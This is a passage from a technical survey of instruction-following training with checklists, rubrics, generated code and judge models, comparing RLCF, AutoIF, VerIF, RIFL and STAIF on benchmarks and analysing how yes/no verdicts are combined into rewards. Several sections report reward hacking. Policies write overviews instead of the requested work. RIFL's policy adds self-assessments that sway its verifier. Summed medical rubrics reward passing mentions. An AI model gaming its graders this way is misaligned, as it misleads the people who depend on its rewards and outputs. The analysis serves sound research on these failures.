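The score is an average with no pass mark, so it doesn't use the "if and only if" in the definition. RLCF uses the score only to compare two answers, labeling the one with the higher total as better. It keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item and trains on them with DPO. Selecting pairs by the difference in total score instead hardly changed the results, so the choice of criterion seems to matter little. Both versions did much worse when the researchers discarded 90% of the pairs.

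RLCF as tested is offline preference training, despite its name, because the policy writes all its answers before training starts. Pyatkin and colleagues had found DPO weaker than GRPO for constraint training, but each of their pairs needed one answer that met every constraint, which left few difficult prompts. RLCF needs only a clear difference between the two answers, so a prompt can contribute a pair even when neither meets every requirement.

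### An item added to every list

In early experiments, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, which Viswanathan and colleagues suspected was reward hacking. For Maya's lunch, an overview might read, "A warm note inviting colleagues to Maya's farewell lunch on Friday at 12:30, with a closing reminder of the time, 12:30." It is under 80 words and gives the time twice, and a lenient judge could also accept that it warmly invites the colleagues, but it isn't an email the user can send.

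To solve this, the team added the same item to every list, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this "universal requirement", an answer should address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and its tone should suit the context. The idea came from earlier researchers, who had added three fixed instructions to a reward model after meeting a similar problem with it. The paper gives no figures for how common the overviews were or how much the new item reduced them.

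Under the team's definition, an answer that passes every item is acceptable, but the overviews were not acceptable. Either the judge passed items it should have failed, or the checklists were missing a requirement. The team responded as if a requirement was missing, which is plausible. Few instructions say that the answer should be the requested work and not a description of it, because people understand that without being told. The candidate-based method would also miss this requirement if the four small models never wrote overviews, which seems likely. The problem appeared only once a policy was training on the score, and people had to notice it.

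The universal requirement also departs from the team's own principles. It combines two questions, both of which take judgement to answer. It is also a fixed criterion, although part of the argument for RLCF is that no fixed set of criteria can cover every prompt.

The fifth item's weight doesn't prevent an overview from winning either. If all five items on Maya's list have a weight of 100, an overview that gets full marks on the original four and zero on the fifth scores 80, which beats the 60 scored by a real email that misses two of the original items. In practice the overview would probably score lower than 80, because the judge's instructions mention directness and tone for every item.

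### Results on five benchmarks

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. For comparison, the team trained the same model with DPO on pairs chosen by four other scorers. Two are reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). The other two use the 72B judge without a checklist. In one, called UltraFeedback, the judge grades every answer under the same four headings as Tülu 3's judge, and in the other it gives a single overall grade. The team also fine-tuned the model on answers written by the 72B model.

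| Training | IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 72B answers | 64.1 | 69.9 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| DPO, four headings | 69.1 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
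| DPO, single grade | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| DPO, checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(For the four headings, the paper prints a FollowBench average of 72.6, but its own figures for the five difficulty levels average 70.1.)

RLCF is the only method in the table that lowered none of the scores. On strict IFEval, however, the gain was only about one prompt out of 541. The loose score rose more, from 75.0% to 77.3%, but the team notes that its models' IFEval scores varied moderately. IF-RLVR added 11 points to a different model's IFEval score but cut its AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Checklists seem to avoid that drop, but they also improve performance much less on constraints that a program can check.

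The gain on FollowBench was largest for instructions with the most constraints. With one constraint, the share of instructions fully satisfied rose from 87.4% to 88.6%, and with five it rose from 54.4% to 61.8%. Among the types of constraint, the biggest rise was for constraints on content, such as asking for an economic forecast that also considers inflation. The model satisfied 60.0% of these before training and 66.4% afterward, while training on Skywork's scores reduced the figure to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with checklists learns to attend to the whole instruction.

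The results with only one of the two kinds of grading don't fit that explanation neatly. The content score was 59.2% with programs alone and 55.2% with the judge alone, both below the starting point. Programs can hardly check content, yet adding them to the judge raised that score by 11 points. On format constraints, which programs check best, the model did better without programs (68.7%) than with them (64.0%). The paper reports no repeat runs, so differences like these may be largely chance.

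RLCF's six-point gain on InFoBench also calls for some caution, because InFoBench grades answers with yes/no questions written for each prompt, which is the same form as the training reward. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are more independent tests, since a judge compares whole answers to ordinary requests. RLCF gained about three points on each.

Skywork did better on both. Its lead on Arena-Hard was only half a point, but on AlpacaEval it reached 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for RLCF. AlpacaEval also has a version that corrects for judges' preference for long answers. On that version, RLCF gained less than a point, from 36.2% to 37.1%, and three of the four rival scorers did better, led by Skywork with 41.5%. So if the goal is answers that a judge prefers overall, training with a good reward model may work better. But training with Skywork also made the model worse at meeting stated constraints.

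### Starting from a base model

The team also applied RLCF to Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training. This raised the share of FollowBench instructions the model fully satisfied from 38.8% to 51.7%, but plain fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8%. RLCF did better than fine-tuning on IFEval and slightly better on InFoBench. On Arena-Hard, the score started at 19.6% and stayed about the same with RLCF, at 19.4%, but fell to 8.8% with fine-tuning.

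The programs lowered this model's scores on some tests. Without them, its FollowBench score rose to 55.3%, nearly level with fine-tuning, and its Arena-Hard score rose to 23.1%. The fine-tuning result on FollowBench is less surprising, because a raw model has not yet learned what an answer looks like, and a worked example teaches it more than a choice between two of its own poor attempts.

### Checklists, single grades and reward models

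The fairest test of the checklist itself is the comparison with a single overall grade. Both methods use the same 72B judge model with almost the same instructions and average 25 grades for each score. Training on the overall grade lowered the InFoBench score by two points, while training on checklists raised it by six. The programs account for only part of the advantage, because RLCF without them still reached 73.8% on FollowBench, compared with 70.3% for the single grade. But RLCF collects 25 grades for every checklist item, so the judge does several times as much work per answer, which may explain some of the benefit.

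A few examples in the paper suggest that a single grade can miss a large difference in quality or exaggerate a small one. In the Spanish case, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both the correct translation and the jumble. The reward model Skywork gave two good sentences containing the word "dense" scores of 33.1 and 8.0. The checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6, so RLCF would probably drop the pair because the scores are too close to be useful for training, whereas training on Skywork's scores might teach the model to prefer one wording over the other.

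Reward models are still better at predicting which answer people prefer. RewardBench tests whether a scorer can pick the better of two answers. In its reasoning category, the checklist scores picked correctly 88.5% of the time, against 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. On difficult chat prompts, they reached 80.7%, ahead of ArmoRM but nine points behind Skywork. The checklists in this test were written from the instruction alone, without sample answers. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains a policy. The claim in their title therefore applies to training, and even there AlpacaEval is an exception.

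Checklists did worst on safety, where they picked the better answer only 71.4% of the time, while both reward models exceeded 90%. This is likely because the checklist items come from the instruction. If a user requests a convincing phishing email, a checklist drawn from that request will include an item on whether the email is convincing, and a refusal will fail it. The team says that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training. None of the five benchmarks tests safety, so the results don't show whether the trained models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

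### The cost of grading

Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three. Most of the grading time went to producing 25 grades per item. Five grades per item took 40 hours and gave about equally good results on IFEval and InFoBench. FollowBench gains became less consistent with any number below 25, especially for constraints on content and situation. Repeated grading therefore seems to matter most for the items that are hardest to judge, which are also the ones a program can't check.

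### Later tests of the approach

The published version of the RLCF paper adds results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Both improved when trained off-policy, meaning on answers they had not written themselves. The benefit therefore extends beyond Qwen models, though this evidence comes from the same team.

Others have since used checklists in online training, which Viswanathan and colleagues had left for future work. *CM2* (2026) describes training an agent that uses software tools over several turns of conversation. The developers used GPT-5 to write a checklist for each turn and trained the agent with GRPO for 680 hours on 64 GPUs. They tried giving credit for each step, each turn or the whole conversation. Credit for each step brought the fastest progress at first but also the earliest and worst collapse, while credit for the whole conversation was the most stable. They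 attribute the collapse to remaining errors in the judge's yes/no decisions, which GRPO can amplify when it compares responses within a group. DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids this particular problem because it doesn't use that group comparison.

The AlpacaEval result may also depend on the version of the method. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to checklist items that separate good answers from bad ones, and reported an 11.8% improvement in AlpacaEval win rate for Qwen3-8B. Their method beat both reward models that score the whole answer and earlier checklist methods.

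It is also unclear how much RLCF's results depend on its judge, which has about ten times as many parameters as the policy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tests this by keeping the checklists fixed and changing the model that grades answers against them. When the policy graded its own answers, its IFEval score was 73.89% before training and 73.83% after 200 steps. A checklist evidently can't make up for a grader that is no better than the model it is grading, at least on constraints like IFEval's.

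*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of generating checklists by giving the lists to eight judges and measuring how well the judges agreed with people. When picking the better of two answers, six of the eight judges agreed least with people when they had no checklist. When rating one answer from 1 to 5, half the judges agreed least when they used the simplest kind of checklist, and did better with none. RLCF falls between these two tasks, since it grades each answer separately but uses only the comparison.

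No method of writing the checklists was best in every case. In checklists that reduced the judge's agreement with human ratings, about 40% of items were harmful, meaning that removing one brought the judge's rating closer to the human rating, though usually only slightly. But when the researchers read a sample of these items, more than 85% seemed usable, and many matched items people had written for the same prompts. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human ratings cause some of the disagreement.

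They also compared generated lists with human-written ones for InFoBench prompts. Some generated items covered points that the prompt didn't state but that mattered for judging the answer. About four in ten of the 116 human-written items were missing from the generated lists. The missing items tended to concern the answer's format, which is often the easiest part for a program to check.

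## Building the checker, from generated code to trained judges

In RLCF, the program passed the jumbled Spanish translation, but a judge made up for the error by scoring the translation zero. A training run that relies more on its verifier needs a more accurate one. Developers have tried to improve accuracy by testing generated code before using it and by choosing or training the judge more carefully.

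### AutoIF and code that has to pass tests

People wrote the checking functions for IFEval and IFTrain by hand, one type of constraint at a time. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write them instead. Its method, AutoIF, starts from a short hand-written list of constraints, such as answering only in words that begin with B. A model rewrites these into many more. For each constraint, it then writes several checking functions in Python and several test cases, which are sample answers paired with the result a correct function should return.

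AutoIF then checks the functions and test cases against each other. It keeps a function only if it runs without errors and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right. It drops any constraint left with no functions or no test cases.

Suppose the constraint is "give the time twice", and the model writes four functions that search for "12:30". Three require exactly two matches, and one accepts two or more. The cross-check keeps a test case with three mentions, labelled as a failure, because it agrees with three of the four functions. It also keeps the lenient function, which gets that case wrong, if the function is right about most of the others. But it discards a test case that says "12:30" once and "half past twelve" once, labelled as a success, because the label contradicts all four functions, though many users would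 be happy with that email. The cross-check keeps the interpretation that most of the samples share, which can be wrong because the same model wrote them all.

The next filter catches functions that check something other than the intended constraint. The model describes in plain language the constraint each function seems to enforce. A second model compares this description with the original wording, and AutoIF discards the constraint if the two contradict each other. For example, if a function for an 80-word limit had its inequality reversed, the model would describe it as "write more than 80 words".

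AutoIF then attaches the surviving constraints at random to real users' requests and has the model write answers. It keeps an answer that passes more than half of the functions. Random pairing causes the same problem as in IF-RLVR. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request for a news article limited to two words. AutoIF therefore has the model score how well the constraint, request and answer fit together, from 1 to 10, and drops samples that score below 8. This filter kept 28% of the samples when the model was Qwen2-72B and 34% when it was GPT-4.

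The filters helped a little. Qwen2-7B met every constraint on 43.6% of IFEval prompts (loose scoring) before training and on 46.6% after fine-tuning and repeated rounds of DPO on AutoIF data. Removing the cross-checks lowered the trained model's score by 1.6 points, removing the fit score by 1.4, and removing the back-translation by 0.8. Removing all three lowered it by 2.2 points, which still left the model slightly better than before training. Replacing Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 as the model that builds the data raised the result to 59.5%. Dong and colleagues connect this to coding ability, since the three models they tried rank in the same order on a programming test and on the final IFEval score. But GPT-4 also wrote the constraints and the answers, so better checking code may explain only part of the difference.

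AutoIF doesn't help with a constraint like "keep the tone warm", because it excludes a constraint from the training data if no working function can check it.

### VerIF and the division of labour

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) check hard constraints with code and soft ones with a judge model. Before training, they compared verification methods on their group's IFBench, a different benchmark from the IFBench of Pyatkin and colleagues. Each example has an instruction and two responses, and the verifier has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. The judges were QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which RLCF also used.

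| Verifier | Pairs that differ on a hard constraint | Pairs that differ on a soft constraint | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so scores as low as 13.2% suggest that a tie counts as a mistake. The combination clearly beats either part alone. The judges did especially badly on length and keywords, which require counting. A judge that identifies the better response in fewer than half of the pairs is hardly reliable, although Peng and colleagues conclude that advanced models can reliably verify soft constraints.

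Their training set, VerInstruct, avoids absurd pairings by drawing its constraints from existing answers. Llama 3.1 70B reads an answer to an existing request and lists constraints that the answer already meets, such as a formal style. A script measures the answer and adds a suitable length limit. At least one sensible answer should therefore satisfy the whole prompt. The set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the code that checks the hard ones. The researchers read these short functions and found almost no errors.

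In training, the code returns 1 only if the answer meets every hard constraint, and the judge returns 1 only if it meets every soft one. The reward is the average of the two. GRPO samples 16 answers for each of 32 prompts, so each step requires checking 512 answers. To save time, the judge, QwQ-32B, checks all the soft constraints on an answer in a single pass.

The main run started from Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8B model. The last column shows the finished Tülu 3, which started from the same model but went through DPO on about 271,000 pairs and its own RLVR stage.

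| Test | Before | After VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF, third turn of a conversation | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| SysBench, following a system prompt | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench (share of constraints met) | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench, many types of constraint | 63.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 7.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 |

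VerIF improved every score, including those for conversations and system prompts, which the training data did not contain. Peng and colleagues used IFEval to pick the best checkpoint, so the IFEval score may be slightly inflated. They also report that training left general ability intact, and in this run the AlpacaEval score nearly tripled. However, the starting model was very weak on that test, and its new score is still far below that of the finished Tülu 3. In a second run, with a 7B reasoning model, IFEval rose from 59.9% to 75.6% while AlpacaEval fell from 16.6% to 15.5%, a much smaller loss than the one IF-RLVR caused.

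The same team then removed parts of the verifier and trained again.

| Verifier during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
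| Code and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Code mattered less in training than the pilot suggested. IFEval scores fell by less than three points when QwQ-32B judged every constraint, although QwQ had been only half as accurate as code on hard constraints. Removing the judge and using only code did far more damage, lowering the CFBench score below its value before training. The choice of judge also mattered. IFEval scores were 7.6 points lower with the older 72B model than with the 32B reasoning model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similarly limited role for code, with a modest average gain from adding it to a model's grades. On 100 VerInstruct prompts, though, adding code meant that the reward less often ranked an answer above one that met more of the checkable constraints.

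QwQ-32B is slow because it writes so much before each verdict. On eight H800 GPUs, it took about 180 seconds to grade one batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore collected about 130,000 of its written verdicts, on answers from six models, and fine-tuned a 7B model to imitate them. IF-Verifier-7B grades a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, using a twelfth of the GPU time. A policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% using QwQ-32B as the judge and 77.1% using the 7B model before fine-tuning. On FollowBench, the policies trained with IF-Verifier-7B and QwQ-32B both scored 68.8%. The 7B judge without fine-tuning gave higher rewards at the start of training, but they grew little afterwards. It was probably too lenient, and when a judge passes most answers, GRPO has few differences to learn from.

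### RIFL and rubrics that people wrote

A model decides what to check in both AutoIF and VerIF, but human experts wrote the rubrics for *AdvancedIF* (2025). This benchmark tests how well models follow complex instructions, including those given over multi-turn conversations or in a system prompt. The public version has 1,645 tasks, according to Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard, where the highest score is now 86.7%. The best model in the original paper scored 77.9%.

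Experts can write rubrics for a benchmark of that size but not for every prompt in a long training run. RIFL, the training method published with the benchmark, uses a rubric generator to write criteria for new instructions. A second trained model, the rubric verifier, checks whether an answer meets them, and its verdicts are the reward for reinforcement learning. RIFL significantly improved instruction following, and experiments that removed one component at a time supported keeping each one.

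This arrangement can check anything an expert would think to ask about an answer, since no criterion has to fit into a Python function. But during training, the policy began to add artifacts, meaning stray material that was not part of the requested answer, and evaluations of its own work that led the verifier to judge it more favorably. In Maya's case, the email might end with the line "This message is warm, under 80 words and gives the time twice." A program that counts words would only add that line to its total, but a judge that reads the email may take the claim as evidence that the criteria are met.

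RIFL's developers responded with extra criteria aimed at this behaviour, much as RLCF's developers had added their universal requirement.

### STAIF and two stages of training

If code suits hard constraints and comparison suits soft ones, a developer could also train on the two kinds at different times. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the soft constraints. It builds answers whose ranking is already known, so it uses no judge during training.

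For each instruction, a strong model writes one answer that follows everything. It then writes three worse ones, each from an altered instruction. The first alteration drops half of the soft constraints, the second drops all of them, and the third reverses them. For Maya's email, the third would ask for a cold tone and get a cold email, with the lunch and the word limit unchanged. The policy learns from all four answers through an extension of DPO. With the same ratio ρ(y) as in DPO, the loss is

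$$-\log\frac{\rho(y^+)^{\beta}}{\rho(y^+)^{\beta}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\rho(y_i^-)^{\beta}}$$

With a single worse answer, this loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss. Using three worse answers instead of one raised the Qwen model's final IFEval score from 85.0% to 87.0%.

The second stage uses GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of hard constraints whose checks it passes. A model wrote the checking functions. Hong and colleagues inspected a sample of 200 by hand and had the model try again, up to four times, if fewer than 95% were correct. On about 1,000 hard constraints, the final functions were 96.3% accurate. An average prompt in their data has about four hard constraints, so if errors fall at random, roughly one prompt in seven has at least one faulty check.

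The StaInstruct dataset contains 31,088 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese. Its constraints follow a mapping, built from real users' prompts, of the kinds of constraint people attach to each kind of task.

From the same Tülu 3 starting point as VerIF, STAIF reached 90.4% on strict IFEval. On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, with its unfamiliar constraints, it went from 22.1% to 50.3%. VerIF's model scores only 23.5% there, barely above the starting point, which weakens Peng and colleagues' claim that their training generalises well to unseen constraints. On CFBench, where most of the difficulty lies outside what code can check, the two are close. STAIF fully satisfied 35% of the instructions and VerIF 33%. (The VerIF paper labels its 72% on CFBench as whole instructions satisfied, but Hong and colleagues' figures indicate that it is the share of single constraints.)

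Hong and colleagues' own experiments suggest that STAIF's lead over VerIF comes mostly from its data, though they take it as support for separate stages. When they skipped the first stage and trained only on hard constraints, the Tülu model still scored 42.2% on IFBench, far above VerIF. A cleaner test of separation used the same data and Qwen model but applied both DPO and RLVR to all constraints together. That version scored 84.5% on IFEval and 41.1% on IFBench, against 87.0% and 44.2% for STAIF. Separating the stages therefore gained about 13 prompts on IFEval and nine on IFBench, in single runs.

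The first stage contrasts answers only on soft constraints, but it also raised the Tülu model's score on IFEval, which tests only hard constraints, from 68.3% to 80.1%. The better answers come from GPT-4.1 or a similarly strong model and also meet the hard constraints, so the policy probably gets somewhat better at meeting them by learning to favour those answers. Plain fine-tuning on STAIF's data reached 77.4% on IFEval.

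The second stage did not undo the first, even though its reward ignores tone and content. The share of CFBench instructions fully satisfied rose slightly during the second stage, from 33% to 35% for the Tülu model and from 46% to 51% for Qwen. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a judge, were also higher after both stages than before training.

### How often judges miss a violation

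These training results don't directly measure how often a verifier is right. For judges, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers collected 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models, and people checked every constraint that a script couldn't. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints. The researchers scored 22 judges' verdicts with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the cases in question and raises few false alarms. They also measured how well each judge ranked several responses to the same prompt, which GRPO depends on. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

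| Who judges | F1 on constraints met | F1 on violations | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

Because 74.6% of constraints are met, a judge that always answered yes would score about 0.85 in the first column. QwQ-32B scores barely above that and Qwen2.5-72B slightly below it, so the figures in that column are less reassuring than they look. The differences between judges show up on violations, which matter more in training because every missed violation rewards an answer that should have lost.

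VerIF uses QwQ-32B as its judge, and that model's lead over Qwen2.5-72B here is consistent with the better training results Peng and colleagues got with it. RLCF's averaged grades probably carry more information from Qwen2.5-72B than a single yes or no does, so 0.251 may understate how useful the model was there. Reward models that give one overall score did even worse at ranking, and none exceeded 0.2.

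Judges were less accurate on constraints about style and situation than on objective ones. Their accuracy also fell when an instruction had more constraints and when the responses were better, so a judge may become less accurate as the policy improves. Human labels are an imperfect standard too, since agreement between annotators was 0.67 in the first round, on a scale where 0 is chance, and reached 0.87 only after review.

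Judges have scored better in other studies, where the tasks were narrower. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked constraints one at a time, each with its own prompt, and its agreement with human experts was 0.82. Checking one constraint at a time probably helped, though the agreement figure doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding agents and found that checking several criteria in one batch saves work but lowers accuracy. VerIF accepts that tradeoff by having QwQ-32B read all the soft constraints at once. The study of agents also found that a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps consistently, though each extra vote adds less.

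### Cost and reach

| System | Check on hard constraints | Check on soft constraints | Where most of the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF | Generated code | None | Writing and filtering data before training |
| VerIF | Generated code | Reasoning model, or a 7B model trained on its verdicts | Running the judge during training |
| RIFL | Trained verifier | Trained verifier | Experts' rubrics, then running the verifier |
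| STAIF | Generated code | Worse answers built on purpose | Model calls and human review before training |

A judge in the training loop easily becomes the largest use of computing resources. VerIF's judge took four-fifths of each step, and *IF-CRITIC* (2025), which describes another judge trained for constraints, reserved 16 of its 24 processors for running the judge or reward model. A checking function, once written, takes almost no compute to run. STAIF trains on soft constraints without a judge in the loop, but its answers are prepared in advance, so they can't address habits that the policy develops later. RIFL's verifier can be fooled, but it grades what the policy actually writes.

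Some constraints fit none of these checks well because they depend on each other. A user might ask for an invitation under 80 words, or under 120 if it includes directions. VerIF would treat these as two limits that both have to hold. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate the whole instruction into a logical formula. Generated code checks individual constraints where possible, and a model checks the rest, including any whose code still fails after three repairs. A solver then checks whether the results together satisfy the formula. The method did significantly better than judges alone on 820 labelled examples, though it still depends on a model translating the instruction correctly.

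*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a scientific solution states its assumptions, keeps its units consistent and stays within the range where a formula applies. Rules are applied first, and two judges must both approve anything the rules can't decide. The judges may not fill in a missing step themselves, so a correct number without the required unit check fails. This makes verdicts easier to audit, but it also rewards a model for writing that it has checked something, which is close to what RIFL's policy did to pass its verifier. SciIF guards against this by requiring evidence that uses the problem's own symbols and values.

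The request itself gets less attention than any of these constraints. To train their small verifier, Peng and colleagues had a model extract constraints from users' instructions, but instructed it not to create checks for the task or its quality. STAIF's extraction prompt has nearly the same rule. STAIF's first stage doesn't make up for this, because both the better answer and the worse ones attempt the request.

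## Combining many yes/no answers into one reward

A checker gives a verdict on each item, but GRPO needs a single number for the whole answer. Suppose a checklist has *K* items, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer passes item *i* and 0 if it fails. Most systems use one of these rewards:

$$R_{\text{all}}=\prod_{i=1}^{K} v_i \qquad R_{\text{share}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i \qquad R_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

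The all-or-nothing reward is given only when every item passes, while the averaged reward is the share of items passed. The weighted reward counts some items more than others, as RLCF does with its importance weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a study of training in fields without a single right answer, also tests a method that uses no formula. A judge reads the whole list and gives one score.

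### Three drafts of Maya's email

Suppose the policy writes three drafts. The long draft warmly invites everyone to the lunch but runs to 95 words and gives the time once. The curt draft invites everyone in 40 words and gives the time twice, but its tone is cold. The third draft, the tribute, is a warm 60-word note that tells colleagues twice that Maya leaves at 12:30 on Friday. It passes every minor item but never mentions the lunch.

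| Draft | Items passed | All-or-nothing | Share passed | Invitation 100, others 60 | Invitation 100, others 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long draft | 1, 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Tribute | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Curt draft | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The all-or-nothing reward gives all the drafts the same failing score, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The averaged reward gives the tribute and the curt draft the same score, so both get an advantage of about +0.7, while the long draft gets −1.4. Training therefore makes the tribute more probable, even though the user has no use for it and could trim the long draft in a minute.

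To fix this, the invitation's weight has to exceed the combined weight of the two items that only the tribute passes, as it does in the last column. If the invitation is weighted 100 and those two items 60 each, the invitation has the largest weight, but the tribute still scores higher than the long draft because its two items add up to 120.

### Easy items that make up for an essential one

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. When all criteria count equally, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

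Their remedy is to ask a model, for every pair of criteria and in both orders, which one matters more. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other. The weights come from the principal eigenvector of the resulting table of ratios, and the model reconsiders its choices if they contradict each other too much. These weights predicted preferences between answers better than equal weights did on six benchmarks, and training with them also produced better models.

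For Maya's email, suppose the model ranks the invitation above each of the other three items and ranks those three equally. The weights are then in the ratio α:1:1:1, and the tribute scores lower than the long draft only if α is above 2. On a list of *K* items, one essential item outweighs all the others combined only if α exceeds *K* − 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics and used a judge model to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses criteria of the kind used in training, while appropriateness uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

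| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must pass together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum of the yes/no answers improved coverage but halved appropriateness. Changing the criteria's weights did not help, while grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The researchers explain that a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the reward as a correct decision on urgent care, and is far easier to write. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

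Every trained version in the table still gives less appropriate responses than the untrained model. Summing doesn't always reduce appropriateness, which rose by 16 points in a parallel experiment on writing. A model can satisfy many medical criteria with a passing mention, and the same is true of criteria for an email that has to contain "12:30".

A developer can also make the essential items a condition for any reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the weighted sum drops to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two of them. If the invitation is essential and the items otherwise count equally, the tribute gets 0, the long draft 0.5 and the curt draft 0.75. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) generalises this idea with a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, since a plain sum ignores those dependencies.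 On Maya's list, the email would then earn credit for its tone only if it were an invitation.

### When all-or-nothing pays off

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response cannot make up for failing one criterion by passing others. This reward scored highest in the most direct test on instruction following, in which *AdvancedIF* compared three rewards for RIFL. Training with the all-or-nothing reward gave a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for the share of criteria passed and 55.7% for a hybrid of the two.

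That benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it passes every criterion, which is also the condition for earning the all-or-nothing reward. The starting model, Llama 4 Maverick, was also strong enough to pass every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts. A weaker policy would more often produce groups in which every answer scores zero. In the medical study, when the developers merged all the criteria for a prompt into a single set that had to pass together, about two-thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards.

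### Why averaging noisy verdicts can help

The verdicts on the drafts so far have been correct, but judges make mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL*, from the AI company Cohere, analyses when averaging the verdicts on checklist items gives a better training signal than a single verdict on the whole answer.

The analysis assumes that an answer should receive a reward of 1 if it satisfies every item and 0 otherwise. A judge giving a single verdict on the whole answer accepts a fully correct answer with probability *p* and rejects an incorrect one with probability *q*. For a judge grading one item, the corresponding probabilities are *p′* and *q′*.

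A yes/no verdict that comes out "yes" with probability μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1/4. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of their average is at most

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\cdot\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{4K}$$

With four items the limit is 1/16, and with eight it is 1/32, so a lucky or unlucky verdict has less effect on the reward when there are more items.

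Averaging also introduces a bias, because it pays for incomplete answers. Let Δ be the share of items that an incorrect answer truly passes. Its expected reward is

$$(1-q')+(p'+q'-1)\,\Delta$$

A perfect judge, with *p′* = *q′* = 1, would give the tribute 0.75 when the target is 0. The averaging causes this error, so more careful judging can't remove it.

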